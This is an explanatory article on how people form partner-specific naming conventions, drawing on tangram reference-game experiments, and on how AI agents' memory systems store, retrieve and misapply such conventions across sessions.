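# Partner-specific conventions and memory in long-running human-agent collaborations

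## What is a partner-specific convention, and what does an agent with memory store?

A partner-specific convention is a way of naming or doing something that two partners have settled on and expect each other, but not outsiders, to follow. People who work together for a while develop such conventions, including names, abbreviations and habits that may mean little to anyone else. Psychologists have studied how these conventions form since the 1960s. AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks for a user, now face the task of forming conventions with their users, because many of them have persistent memory and can use information from one session in a later one.

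In an invented example, an analyst gives an agent a table of March sales in which some rows appear twice. The agent deletes the duplicates and saves the result as `sales_v2.csv`, next to the original. The analyst writes, "Let's use the clean file from here on." The agent replies that it will run the regional totals on the clean file, and by the end of the afternoon both use the phrase without explaining it. The word "clean" alone doesn't identify the table, since another analyst might call a file clean once someone has filled in its missing values. This pair could also have called the file "version two" or "the short one".

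David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) treats conventions as solutions to coordination problems, in which each party does well only if their choices match, and more than one match would work. Here the analyst chooses a phrase and the agent chooses a file, and both succeed only if the agent opens the table she means. When she says "the clean file", she expects the agent to open the table without duplicates. The agent opens it because it expects her to mean that table, and neither gains by departing from the practice alone. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) draws two conditions from Lewis and later writers. A convention is to some degree arbitrary, and stable expectations about other people sustain it. The paper's example is "espresso", which a customer can order from a stranger in any American café. "The clean file" also meets both conditions, but only the analyst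 and the agent share the convention.

Some people would not call such a small, short-lived arrangement a convention. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that speakers bring general expectations to a conversation, which he called "prior theories", but succeed because of "passing theories", the meanings they work out with a particular partner. He concluded that "there is no such thing as a language" and stopped using convention to explain communication. Hawkins and colleagues use the word for both a community's lasting meanings and a pair's local ones, and try to explain both with one model.

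Several other terms describe parts of what happened between the analyst and the agent. *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies* (Bovet, Knutsen and Fossard, 2023) defines a conceptual pact as a temporary agreement on how to refer to a thing. A conceptual pact is therefore a partner-specific convention about naming, and Hawkins and colleagues call it an "ad hoc convention". Partners can also have conventions about how they work, for instance that the agent shows its plan before it starts any job that will run for an hour. Lexical entrainment is the tendency of partners to reuse the same words for the same thing. It is visible in a transcript, but it is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, since people may repeat a word simply because they have just heard it.

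Common ground is what partners know they share and take each other to know they share. The analyst's private name for the original table, "the mess", is not common ground, even though the agent might well guess what she meant by it. If the agent keeps no memory of the afternoon, the analyst will go on believing that they share knowledge that only she still has.

Speakers use common ground to decide how much to say. Fitting a message to what a particular listener knows is called audience design. Bovet and colleagues give the example of a person who tells an old friend about going to "our favorite restaurant", but tells someone who has never heard of the place about a vegetarian Indian restaurant in the old town. The analyst does the same when she writes to her manager about "the March sales table without the duplicate rows".

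Psychologists study this under controlled conditions with the reference game. One participant, the director, describes an item from a set so that another, the matcher, can pick it out, and the pair usually goes through the same items for many rounds. The items are often tangrams, abstract figures with no ready name. In an example from Bovet and colleagues, a director starts with a whole clause about a person skating with both arms stuck out in front, and some rounds later says only "the ice skater". Speakers also switch from "an ice skater" to "the ice skater" once they believe that the partner can identify the figure from the phrase. Likewise, an analyst who says "the clean file" believes that the agent can identify the file.

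### Conventions, preferences and facts

During the same week the agent may also learn that the analyst likes short answers and that she works in Leeds. It could store both alongside the convention in a list headed "things to remember about this user", but the three items depend on different things. The convention depends on both the analyst and the agent. Her liking for short answers is a preference, which lasts as long as she holds it, whatever the agent expects. That she works in Leeds is a fact, which is true regardless of what anyone wants or expects.

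The fact becomes false when she moves to the York office, and checking the staff directory would correct it. The preference fails when she changes her mind or when the agent applies it to a situation she hadn't considered, and only she can say where it stops applying. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who enjoys jokes and emojis in everyday chat but would not want them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time.

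A convention can break even if neither the world nor her preferences change. Suppose she starts using "the clean file" for a newer table that includes April, but the agent keeps opening the March table. Checking the disk won't reveal the problem, because the stored entry still points to a real file, and whether she likes the name is irrelevant. The convention has broken because she and the agent now expect the name to refer to different tables. A convention that works for the two of them can also fail with a third person. A colleague who hears "the clean file" may think she understands it, because "clean" is an ordinary word, and open a different table.

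Memory systems often store the three kinds in the same way. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives three examples of things a user might save: a request for vegetarian recipes only, that the user owns no car, and that the user teaches English. In the test built by Yoon and colleagues, each user's memory holds about 152 items, five of them preferences and the rest facts. Some products sort what they keep. According to Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, the notes the agent writes for itself come in four types: "user" (role, expertise and working preferences), "feedback" (corrections, and approaches the user has confirmed), "project" (ongoing work, deadlines, decisions) and "reference" (where to find outside information). A job title and a taste for short answers would both fall under "user". "The clean file" might go under "feedback" or "project",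 but neither label marks it as depending on two parties. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that Google's assistant Gemini now shows users a summary of its memory under background, relationships, work, interests and preferences; agreed names have no heading of their own there either.

The sorting matters because misclassifying a note changes what the agent does. An agent could condense the analyst's remark to "The user likes clean data", which is a preference. The next time she uploads a table, the agent might delete repeated rows without being asked, even though they could be separate purchases of the same item by the same customer.

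### How information gets from one session to the next

A language model produces its output from its weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and its context window, which is the text it is given. The window holds the user's messages, the model's replies, any files it has opened and any instructions the software has added. During the first afternoon, the model can interpret "the clean file" without a memory system because the remark that established the phrase is still in the window. But each new Claude Code session starts with what Anthropic calls "a fresh context window", and chat assistants likewise begin a new conversation without the text of the old one. Information from an earlier session can affect a later one only if it is loaded into the window from storage or has changed the weights.

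A system can bring information back into the context window with a saved note, a short text that it writes in one session and loads in another. The simplest design, which Yoon and colleagues describe as widely adopted, puts the stored memory at the start of every new conversation. This works while the memory is short. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines, or 25 kilobytes, of an index file when a session starts, and the agent opens more detailed notes when it judges that it needs them.

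Another approach is retrieval from past conversations, in which the system keeps old transcripts, searches them for passages relevant to the present request and adds what it finds to the context window. A transcript preserves more than a note does, including who proposed the name and how the other responded. But transcripts help only if the system searches them, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT searches the user's history only when context seems likely to improve the response. Shorthand made of ordinary words may not prompt a search, because a request like "Run the totals on the clean file" seems complete and gives little sign that there is anything to look up.

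Project instruction files work differently, because people usually write them. Claude Code's is called CLAUDE.md; other coding agents use a similar file, AGENTS.md, which Claude Code can also read. Anthropic advises teams to put build commands, coding standards and naming conventions in CLAUDE.md, which the team shares through version control, the system that tracks changes to a project's files. The agent reads the file at the start of every session. An analyst who adds "the clean file means `sales_v2.csv`" to the shared file turns a convention between her and the agent into a rule for everyone on the project, including colleagues who never agreed to it and may use the phrase differently. Anthropic warns that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. Personal instructions can go in a separate, private file.

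The last route is to change the model's weights by further training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves a setting switched on, but by default it does not do this for business and education workspaces. This kind of training is poorly suited to partner-specific conventions because many users share one set of weights. A phrase that two parties coined would most likely be lost among millions of other conversations, and any effect it did have would extend to users who had no part in it. A developer could avoid this by training separate weights for each user, but that would be expensive.

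In late 2026 the main assistants combine several of these routes. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves individual topics during a chat, uses retrieval to search past chats and keeps a separate memory for each project. Google says Gemini personalizes its answers using past chats, the user's instructions and connected apps. All three companies give users some way to correct what the assistant has kept.

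### "The clean file" from remark to action

To use the analyst's remark later, the system has to write something down, retrieve it, and act on it. An error can occur at any of these steps.

Write time is when an item goes into memory. Sometimes the user asks for it ("remember that..."), sometimes the agent decides during the conversation that a remark is worth keeping, and sometimes a separate process reviews the conversations later. An older version of Claude's memory, which a few organizations still use, rebuilds its summary every 24 hours, so a name coined in the morning might be missing from a new chat that afternoon. The current version saves during the chat. The agent or process that writes the item also decides how much context to keep. A bare note might read "Clean file: `sales_v2.csv`". A fuller note would add its provenance (who said it, when and in what situation) and its scope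 (the people, tasks and period for which the convention holds). It might record that the analyst said this on Monday, after the agent had removed duplicate rows, and that the name applies to this analyst and the March sales work until new data arrive.

If a saved memory doesn't record how a name arose, that history is hard to recover. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a saved memory can outlast the conversation it came from, and once the user deletes that conversation, the memory's wording is the only evidence left of the name's origin. A name can also turn up outside the project it was meant for. Anthropic explains that Claude can, by default, refer to a project's memory in chats outside that project, where "the clean file" may mean something else or nothing at all.

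On Thursday the analyst opens a new session and types, "Run the regional totals on the clean file." The system must now retrieve the note and use it, a stage called read time. Many systems retrieve by similarity, picking the stored items closest in meaning to the request. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*: a user asks for audio to fall asleep to, the system retrieves a stored liking for strongly rhythmic music because both concern listening, and the model recommends fast tracks. The analyst's request would match Monday's note well, but it would match a January note about a different "clean file" equally well, so the agent cannot tell from similarity alone which file she means. Notes can also go out of date between writing and reading. OpenAI gives the example of a note that the user is planning a birthday party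 for "next Saturday", which is no longer accurate once that Saturday has passed.

The agent then has to use what it has retrieved, and a model can fail at this separate step even when it has the right note. Yoon and colleagues found that all ten models they tested could recall every preference in memory, yet each applied some of those preferences where they did not belong. In the analyst's case, use means that the agent turns the phrase into a file path, opens the table, adds up the sales by region and perhaps sends the result to her manager. She can see a misplaced joke in a letter, but she may not notice totals from the wrong table because they look just like totals from the right one.

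Keeping conventions in memory creates three risks. Stale memory is a stored item that is no longer right. For example, the analyst receives corrected data on Wednesday, but the agent still opens Monday's file on Thursday. A misattributed preference is one that the agent stores or applies as the user's although she does not hold it, or not in that situation. For example, the agent treats "let's use the clean file" as a standing wish to have duplicates deleted. Cross-user contamination occurs when a convention that is valid only for one user harms another user's results. For example, a colleague who shares the agent asks for "the clean file", meaning the one with the missing values filled in, and gets figures from the analyst's table.

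## How do two people build a shorthand?

The analyst and the agent established "the clean file" in two messages. The analyst proposed the name, and the agent used it in its reply. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argue that speakers and listeners generally establish references together in this way. A speaker may say a name with a rising tone to find out whether the listener knows it, or run out of words and let the listener finish. In one exchange that Wilkes-Gibbs recorded, a speaker got as far as "That tree has, uh, uh" and the listener supplied "tentworms". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs were arguing against what they call the literary model, in which a speaker, like someone writing for distant readers, only has to choose a phrase that identifies what she means and say it.

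### Proposing and accepting

On this account, a reference consists of a presentation and an acceptance. When a man says "the dog that just barked" to a woman, he assumes that she can hear him, that she will agree the animal fits the description, and that the description is enough for her to pick it out. She can accept by nodding or saying "right", or by letting the conversation go on, which both of them take as a sign that she has understood.

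If the listener hasn't followed, she might ask "Which one?" or object that the thing is a toy. One of them then has to change the description by correcting part of it, adding to it, or replacing it. The other person judges the new version in the same way, and the cycle repeats until both accept one.

Partners stop clarifying when they believe the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Someone who has to drive to an address will set that criterion higher than someone making small talk about where people live. Partners also try to keep their combined effort low, so a speaker in a hurry may knowingly offer a poor description because the listener can help fix it faster than the speaker can think of a better one.

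A listener can accept a phrase without understanding it. He may not notice that he has misunderstood, or he may pretend to follow because questioning a phrase the speaker used confidently could offend her or make him look slow. The agent's reply that it would run the totals on the clean file counts as an acceptance, but the agent could have written the same words while referring to the wrong table.

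### Twelve figures, six rounds

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested their account with a reference game. Sixteen Stanford undergraduates worked in pairs, with an opaque screen between the partners. Both partners had the same 12 tangram figures on cards. One partner, the director, had the cards in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had to put their own cards in that order while the two talked as much as they liked. The experimenters reordered both partners' cards at random between rounds, and the six rounds took about 25 minutes.

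Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, with the steepest drop between the first two rounds. Their speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. The error rate over the whole game was only 2%, so the pairs lost little accuracy by being brief.

The transcripts reveal where many of the words went. The table gives the percentage of figure placements in which each kind of exchange occurred.

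| Kind of exchange | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director names the figure, matcher says "okay" | 18 | 55 | 75 | 80 | 88 | 84 |
| Matcher asks for more description | 36 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Matcher adds a detail and asks the director to confirm it | 37 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Matcher offers a different description | 10 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
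| Partners check again after an acceptance | 35 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

In the first round, partners spent much of their talk on questions, additions and checks. From the third round on they seldom needed these, because the director could reuse some version of a description the matcher had already accepted. The descriptions also got shorter. One director began with something "like an angel flying away", mentioned its two arms, and by the last round said only "the angel". Sometimes only one detail remained, as when "the guy in a sleeping bag" became "sleeping bag".

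In a review of 23 studies that used matching tasks, Bovet and colleagues point out that researchers have interpreted a falling word count as evidence of common ground, of a drop in the pair's effort, or of audience design. To choose between these interpretations, experimenters have to change something about the conversation and see whether the word count still falls.

### What the listener contributes

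Speakers shorten a repeated description much more when the listener can respond, so repetition alone doesn't account for the full effect. In a 1966 experiment by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, some speakers described abstract drawings to a partner who could say "uh-huh", "which one?" or "got it", while others spoke into a tape recorder for a future listener. According to Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, descriptions fell from an average of ten words to two when the partner could respond, and did not shorten at all when the speaker talked to the recorder. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe the same experiment more cautiously and write only that people talking to a recorder don't shorten their references as much.

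Hupet and Chantraine (1992) had participants describe the same items over several rounds with no listener present. Before each round, the experimenters told some participants that a different person would later hear the description, and told others that it would be the same person as before. Participants who expected a new listener each time had no reason to be brief, and they used more and more words. The other group is more informative. Those participants believed that one person would hear everything, so they could have relied on what that person had already heard, yet their word counts stayed constant. They used definite phrases slightly more often ("the" where they might have said "a") but never arrived at a short label like "the angel".

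When the partner is absent, the speaker can't learn whether a description worked, and the listener can't improve it. These experiments don't separate the two effects, but the tangram transcripts suggest that both matter, since matchers asked questions, supplied details and sometimes replaced the director's description with a better one. Clark and Bangerter also cite later studies, including Clark and Krych (2004), in which people who had no feedback produced worse references, some of them impossible to understand.

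Typed conversation falls in between. Philip Cohen (1985), whose work Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs discuss, had one person tell another how to assemble a water pump, either by telephone or through linked keyboards. Instructors on the telephone were more likely to ask their partner to identify a part before going on. People at keyboards could not time interruptions as well or use tone of voice, and they checked in less detail. The analyst and her agent also type to each other.

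Michael Schober and Herbert Clark (1989) compared matchers with overhearers, who heard the same words but could not speak to the director. According to Fay (2000), the overhearers understood much less than the people in the conversation. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) restates the explanation that partners build their understanding together, while an overhearer only hears the result. A director stops describing a figure once the matcher has identified it, and an overhearer who needs one more detail has no way to ask for it.

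Outsiders can still often understand the resulting shorthand. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (2025), Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues gave outsiders written transcripts of single turns of a tangram game and asked them to pick the right figure out of 12. They succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing, though the original partners did better. Descriptions from the last round tended to be somewhat harder to understand than those from the first, and the hardest were those least like other groups' descriptions of the same figures. Pairs seem to build their names from ordinary meanings, which lets a stranger guess well. The outsiders in this experiment also learned after each choice whether they had been right, feedback that the colleague who misreads "the clean file" would not get.

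### From "shoe" to "pennyloafer" and back

Two people can keep calling an object "the shoe" without remembering what they said before. If a speaker always picks the shortest phrase that distinguishes the object from whatever else is in view, the same view will produce the same phrase each time. The psychologist David Olson proposed an account of this kind in 1970. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark, in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996), call such accounts ahistorical. In these accounts, the choice depends on what the phrase has to distinguish, how readily a word comes to mind and which features of the object currently stand out. A historical account adds the partners' past, including how recently and how often they have used a term and how they have agreed to see the object.

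Some earlier results were also evidence against a purely ahistorical account. Speakers in Krauss and Weinheimer's task saw the same few drawings in every round, so the same description should have worked throughout. Yet one speaker went from "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" to "the martini". Subtler evidence comes from the tangram game, where the last cards in each round are the easiest to describe because fewer remain to confuse them with. An ahistorical speaker should save about as many words from this in round six as in round one, but directors' descriptions shrank by 4.6 words with each successive card in the first round, 1.0 in the second and 0.4 in the sixth. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that the partners had come to rely on names they had already accepted rather than on which cards were left. However, descriptions were down to about eight words per figure by then,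 so there may have been little left to cut.

In a cleaner test by Brennan and Clark, pairs played a matching game with pictures of everyday objects. While the set contained only one shoe, "the shoe" was enough to identify it. The experimenters then added other shoes, so directors had to be more specific, for instance by saying "the pennyloafer". Finally, the experimenters removed the extra shoes, and "the shoe" was enough again.

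Both accounts predict the switch to "pennyloafer", since "the shoe" no longer identifies a single shoe. They differ once the other shoes are gone. An ahistorical speaker should go straight back to "shoe", which is shorter, more common and now sufficient. The historical account predicts that speakers will tend to keep "pennyloafer", and keep it longer the more often the pair has used it.

In the first experiment, speakers often kept saying "pennyloafer". Clark and Bangerter, who use "dress shoe" as the example when they describe this work, write that most speakers kept the longer name even though it was more informative than necessary. A second experiment varied how often pairs had used the specific term before the context became simple again. Pairs who had established the term more firmly kept it longer before going back to the plain word. In a third experiment, speakers who changed partners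 were less inclined to keep the specific name.

These results show that speakers don't look only at the present array, but they give weaker evidence about what in the past matters. A person who labels photographs alone also gets used to a label, increasingly so with use, so the frequency effect fits private habit as well as it fits agreement between two people. The third experiment helps distinguish these explanations because a private habit should survive a change of partner.

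Brennan and Clark found that speakers tended to hedge a description when they first offered it, with phrases like "kind of" or "looks like", and to drop the hedge as the pair kept using the term. The tangram directors hedged 42% of the descriptions that compared a figure to something, such as a person meditating, but only 4% of those that listed its geometric parts. Both people can see that a figure has a diamond on top of a square, but the listener may not see the resemblance the speaker suggests.

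When the context changed, speakers dropped "the shoe" if it no longer identified the object, but they did not drop "pennyloafer" just because a shorter word would now do. Partners seem somewhat reluctant to give up an established name for a small gain in efficiency. Otherwise they would have to renegotiate names whenever the surroundings changed.

### Could it all be priming?

Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed a simpler mechanism in 2004. When people hear or say a word, it stays active in memory for a while and becomes easier to produce again, an effect called priming. Since each partner's words prime the other's, the two drift toward the same vocabulary and sentence structures, and eventually toward the same understanding of the situation. Most of this happens automatically, so neither partner needs to keep track of what the other knows.

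There is good evidence for some automatic processes of this kind. *Controlling the Intelligibility of Referring Expressions in Dialogue* reports experiments in which speakers named landmarks on a map. People tend to pronounce a word less clearly when they repeat it, and these speakers did so even when talking to a second listener who had not heard the first mention. They also did so after a listener had told them that the landmark wasn't on her map. The loss of clarity therefore does not seem to depend on what the listener has heard or knows. The paper's explanation combines fast priming, which depends on what the speaker knows, with slower, optional reasoning about the listener.

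Pronunciation isn't the same as word choice, however, and priming is a poor explanation for why descriptions lose words, because it makes a word more likely to return. After a director has said that a figure looks like an angel flying away with two arms, "flying" and "arms" should be as primed as "angel". Priming doesn't explain why those two words disappear while "angel" stays, or why descriptions seldom get shorter when no partner responds. Hupet and Chantraine's speakers could have primed themselves with the words they had said in every earlier round, but their descriptions did not get shorter.

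Priming could help explain why a speaker alone in a room doesn't settle on a term, since that speaker never hears a partner repeat the phrase. But it doesn't explain how speakers know which words they can safely omit. On the collaborative account, the director learns this from the partner's responses, because each "okay" after a shorter version shows that the missing words weren't needed. Hawkins and colleagues later built a formal model of this kind of learning.

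Priming remains a plausible reason why partners reuse a term at all, and probably part of why "pennyloafer" persists.

### Agreeing on a way of seeing

In the first round of the tangram game, no director opened with a phrase like "the ice skater". Each described the figure instead ("looks like a person who's..."), although both partners knew that they had identical sets. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's pilot with pictures of common animals, many directors said "the zebra" or "the bear" right away. They could do so because everyone already sees a zebra as a zebra, whereas partners must first agree on what a tangram looks like.

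Partners therefore agree on a perspective as well as a word. Some pairs saw one figure as an ice skater, and others saw it as a ballerina. Within a pair, switching from "ice skater" to "ballerina" would imply that something was wrong with the old way of seeing the figure, even though both names refer to the same card. Galati and Brennan (2010) explain that using the same term lets partners signal that they believe they are talking about the same thing and viewing it in the same way.

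Partners can understand each other without sharing a perspective, though less efficiently. One pair never agreed on how to see a certain figure, and its director ended up calling it "your monk and my machine-gun". Both knew which card that was, but the phrase included two descriptions, while most pairs needed only one. By the sixth round, 77% of directors' references relied on a resemblance alone, and few still mentioned geometric parts. A resemblance describes the whole figure at once, which makes it easier to agree on than a list of shapes.

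The analyst's phrase also reflects a perspective on the table. Calling it "the clean file" suggests that it is fit for use and the original is not, while "version two" would identify the same file without that judgment. An agent that stores only the file's path loses this part of what the two of them agreed on, and may not understand why she objects when it takes a figure from the original table.

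A perspective is also only a proposal until the partner accepts it. In one tangram exchange, a director described a figure as a person carrying something that stuck out to the left, and then as an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether it was the guy pointing to the left. The director agreed and used the matcher's description in the next round. Someone who had recorded the director's first description as the pair's name for the figure would have saved a phrase that neither of them used again.

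Several pairs revisited descriptions they had already agreed on. According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, partners can do this whenever they have some reason to think the earlier acceptance was a mistake.

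## How far is a shorthand tied to one partner, and what kind of memory does that take?

A director in a tangram game may first describe a figure as "someone that looks like they're trying to climb stairs" and, six rounds later, call it "stair climber". The short label distinguishes the figure from the other 11, so the director could use it with anyone. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, tested whether directors do this when a second matcher replaces the first.

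### Describing the figures to someone new

Thirty-two directors each played six rounds with one matcher and six more with another, using the same 12 figures throughout. Eight of the second matchers spent the first six rounds sitting silently at the director's table, where they could see the director's cards and hear everything. Another eight watched the cards and listened on a monitor in the next room, and the director knew they were watching. Eight more sat about two metres behind the director, where they could hear every word but could not see the figures. The remaining eight did an unrelated task in a separate room.

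The table shows what happened when the second matcher took over. Speakers use "definite" names, such as "the stair climber" or just "stair climber", when they expect the listener to know what they mean.

| Second matcher's earlier position | Words per figure, last round with first matcher | Words per figure, first round with second matcher | Time for that round (seconds) | Definite names in that round |
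|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the director's table | 9 | 15 | 70 | 86% |
| Watching on a monitor | 11 | 23 | 128 | 50% |
| Listening without seeing | 10 | 46 | 217 | 18% |
| In a separate room | 8 | 30 | 196 | 10% |

With a new partner who knew none of the shorthand, directors went from 8 words per figure back up to 30. Practice helped a little, since the same directors had needed 41 words in their first round with the old partner. But from the second round on, they used almost as many words with the new partner as they had in the same rounds with the old one. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark found no sign that any director tried to use their practice to shorten the process, by identifying a figure once and then announcing that they would call it "stair climber" from then on.

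Matchers who had heard the whole first conversation without seeing the figures gained nothing from it. Hearing a figure described may not be enough to recognize it later, and directors seem to have allowed for this. They used even more words with these matchers than with complete newcomers, though the reason is less clear, and the two groups did not differ reliably in time.

Directors worked faster and used more definite names with the people at the table than with the people at the monitor, even though they knew both groups had the same information. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's explanation is that a speaker can see whether someone beside her is paying attention and can take that person's silence as a sign of understanding, whereas someone in another room may have stopped listening. The comparison isn't perfect, since the monitor group came from a different university and the difference in word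 counts fell just short of statistical significance. Still, with the person at the table, every director used a definite name for the first figure without waiting for proof that the person had followed.

In Brennan and Clark's experiment with everyday objects, speakers who changed partners were also less inclined to keep saying "pennyloafer". *Global Similarities and Multifaceted Differences in the Production of Partner-Specific Referential Pacts* (Nadig, Seth and Sasson, 2015) reports a similar result for neurotypical directors, who kept an established description for the same matcher but not for a new one who arrived in the fourth round. Autistic adults with similar verbal ability also shortened their descriptions as the game went on, but they distinguished less sharply between the two matchers and were less likely to take up the new matcher's suggestions.

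Children show part of the adult pattern. In Branigan, Bell and McLean (2016), *Do You Know What I Know?*, 8- to 10-year-olds described tangrams to one child and then to another who had taken part silently, overheard or been absent. The speakers adjusted the length of their descriptions to what the new child had experienced, but not their choice between "a" and "the". Building a shorthand and tracking who shares it may therefore be partly separate skills, although Nadig and colleagues tested only 13 people in each group.

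### Speakers who keep the old name

Speakers sometimes keep using an established name with a new partner. In *The emergence and adaptation of referential conventions in dialogue*, Castillo (2019) had pairs establish detailed names for pictures, then simplified the set so that a plain word was enough. In one experiment, speakers kept the detailed names with the same partner, a former overhearer and a newcomer. In a second experiment with more pictures, speakers kept the detailed names with the old partner and the overhearer but switched to plain words with the newcomer.

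The type of name probably matters here. A newcomer who hears "the pennyloafer" can still find the only shoe on the table, so the speaker loses little by keeping the longer term. With "stair climber", the newcomer may have no idea which tangram to pick. Keeping a name that any listener would understand is therefore weak evidence that the speaker has ignored the change of partner. This doesn't explain why Castillo's two experiments had different results. Castillo suggests that speakers weigh their own effort against the partner's needs, and that the balance can shift with the task.

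People may also prefer their own wording even when they know how the other person sees a thing. In *Stick or Switch*, Rogers and Fay (2016) asked 112 people to write descriptions of 18 abstract shapes. The participants saw how an addressee had described each shape and chose which of the two descriptions to send back to that addressee. They sent their own 67% of the time. When they judged that a stranger would understand only their own description, they chose it in 87% of cases, and when they judged that a stranger would understand only the addressee's, they still chose their own in 23%. Both descriptions were in front of them, so forgetting can't explain the choice. However, they had not talked with the addressee and hadn't agreed on any wording.

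### Hearing a name from someone else

A speaker might give a newcomer a long description out of caution, even if she doesn't think the short name is specific to her first partner. Experiments on listening avoid this problem by measuring what people expect a particular speaker to say. Researchers track a listener's eyes while someone asks for an object. How quickly the listener looks at the right object indicates how easy the request was to understand.

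In *When conceptual pacts are broken* (Metzing and Brennan, 2003), participants worked with two assistants who took turns in the room, so that neither seemed to know what names the other had used. A participant and one assistant settled on a name for an object, such as "the shiny cylinder". Later, either assistant asked for the object, using the old name or a new one such as "the silver pipe".

Participants found the object equally quickly whichever assistant used the old name. When the assistant who had established that name switched to a new one, they took about 286 milliseconds longer than when the other assistant, a newcomer, used the new name, and they looked more at other objects first. Listeners apparently took a change of name by the same speaker as a possible sign that she meant something else. The newcomer had not agreed on a name with them, and her use of the new one caused no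 detectable difficulty. The experiment was small, with 24 participants and eight objects.

Other experiments found no difference between speakers. The first eye-tracking study in Kronmüller and Barr's (2015) review, *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension*, is by Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar (2002). Their listeners found an object about 1.5 seconds sooner when they already had a name for it. This advantage was almost the same whether they had learned the name from the current speaker or from a recorded voice that the speaker could not hear.

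Barr and Keysar also ran a test with everyday words. A woman first named one picture "sportscar" and another "carnation", because other cars and flowers were in view. Later the car and the carnation appeared together, and a speaker said just "car". A listener who expects the earlier names should look briefly at the flower, because "carnation" begins with the same sound. Listeners did this, but no more when the woman spoke than when a man who had just arrived did.

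Shintel and Keysar (2007) varied what listeners could assume the speaker knew. Some listeners watched a video of the speaker naming objects alone, so they had no reason to think she knew what they had learned. Others watched it with her or learned the names by playing the game with her. When she later changed a name, all of them slowed down by about the same amount. Listeners can therefore expect a speaker to be consistent without having agreed on anything with her. The experiments don't show whether listeners expect the same name from a different person, because the speaker never changed.

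### Live partners and the first second of listening

Sarah Brown-Schmidt (2009) argued that recordings and one-sided speech had hidden the effect of the partner, because people establish common ground by talking to each other. In two experiments with live conversation, listeners looked at an object sooner when its name was repeated by the person who had established it than when somebody else said it. The difference appeared within 200 to 600 milliseconds of the start of the name. When she removed the participants' replies from recordings of the live conversations and played the result to new listeners, the difference disappeared.

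However, live conversation can't be the whole explanation. Kronmüller and Barr point out that William Horton and Daniel Slaten (2012) found the same advantage with recorded speakers. They also note that Brown-Schmidt's recordings contained only one side of a conversation, which may have made them harder to follow than speech written for a recording. Conversely, Brown-Schmidt's live experiments gave little sign of the delay that Metzing and Brennan had found when a speaker switched away from her own term.

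Kronmüller and Barr combined data from 10 experiments, most of it raw. They tracked how much more listeners looked at the right object than at the others over the first 1.5 seconds after speech began. They found three effects, each with different timing.

The largest effect came from hearing an old name instead of a new one, whoever was speaking. It began at about 200 milliseconds, was reliable by 400 and lasted to the end of the period. Hearing the old name from the person who had established it brought a small extra benefit at first, but this peaked at about 450 milliseconds and was no longer reliable by 700. Listeners were at a disadvantage when a speaker dropped her own term for a new one, compared with when a newcomer used a different term. This difference became reliable only at about 800 milliseconds and then persisted. The meta-analysis therefore contradicts Barr's own earlier conclusion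 that the speaker makes no difference.

Kronmüller and Barr also estimated how much of the effect depends on the partner. Let *S* be the benefit of an old name over a new one when the speaker is the person who established the old name, and let *D* be the same benefit when the speaker is someone else. Their index is

2*S* / (*S* + *D*) − 1.

The index is 0 if listeners benefit equally with both speakers (*S* = *D*) and 1 if they benefit only with the original speaker (*D* = 0). The average was 0.55, so *D* was a little under a third of *S*. About 45% of the average benefit did not depend on who was speaking.

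That share may arise because listeners follow a simple rule that old names go with old things and new names with new things. Kronmüller and Barr also suggest that people may interpret speech as if it came from a generic speaker who knows everything the listener knows. Either habit would usually work well in a single conversation, because everyone present has heard the same names.

The averages combine experiments that used names of different lengths and displays with different numbers of objects. Few of these experiments included a condition in which the object had no earlier name. Without that comparison, the early advantage of old names could mean that old names help, that new ones hinder, or both.

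### A model of the partner, a memory cue or a single fact

Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall asked in 1981 how a speaker could know that she and her listener share a name for something. If she must know that he knows it, that he knows that she knows it, and so on without end, she could never finish checking. They proposed that people instead keep a kind of diary of occasions when speaker, listener and object were openly present together. A director with such a diary could look up whether this matcher was there when "stair climber" came to mean this figure. On this view, people use a fairly detailed model of what each partner knows to choose names.

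*The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* (Horton and Brennan, 2016) defends two simpler accounts, each of which Horton or Brennan had helped develop. The first, from Horton and Richard Gerrig (2005), relies only on ordinary memory. People store an episode with its details, including who was there. When they later meet one of those people, the stored details that match the present situation become active automatically, a process called resonance. The partner's face or voice then brings the name to mind, and the speaker need not think about what the partner knows.

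The evidence that Horton and Brennan discuss most comes from an experiment Stellmann and Brennan ran in the early 1990s. Two pairs matched the same tangrams for four rounds, swapped partners for four rounds, then returned to their original partners for four more. One pair called one figure "the bell bottomed jumper", and the other called it "the anchor". After the swap, the director from the first pair told her new partner that it "looks like maybe a person jumping in the air" and offered "a candle" as an alternative. They eventually settled on "anchor". The other new pair took 27 turns to reach "bell-bottom anchor".

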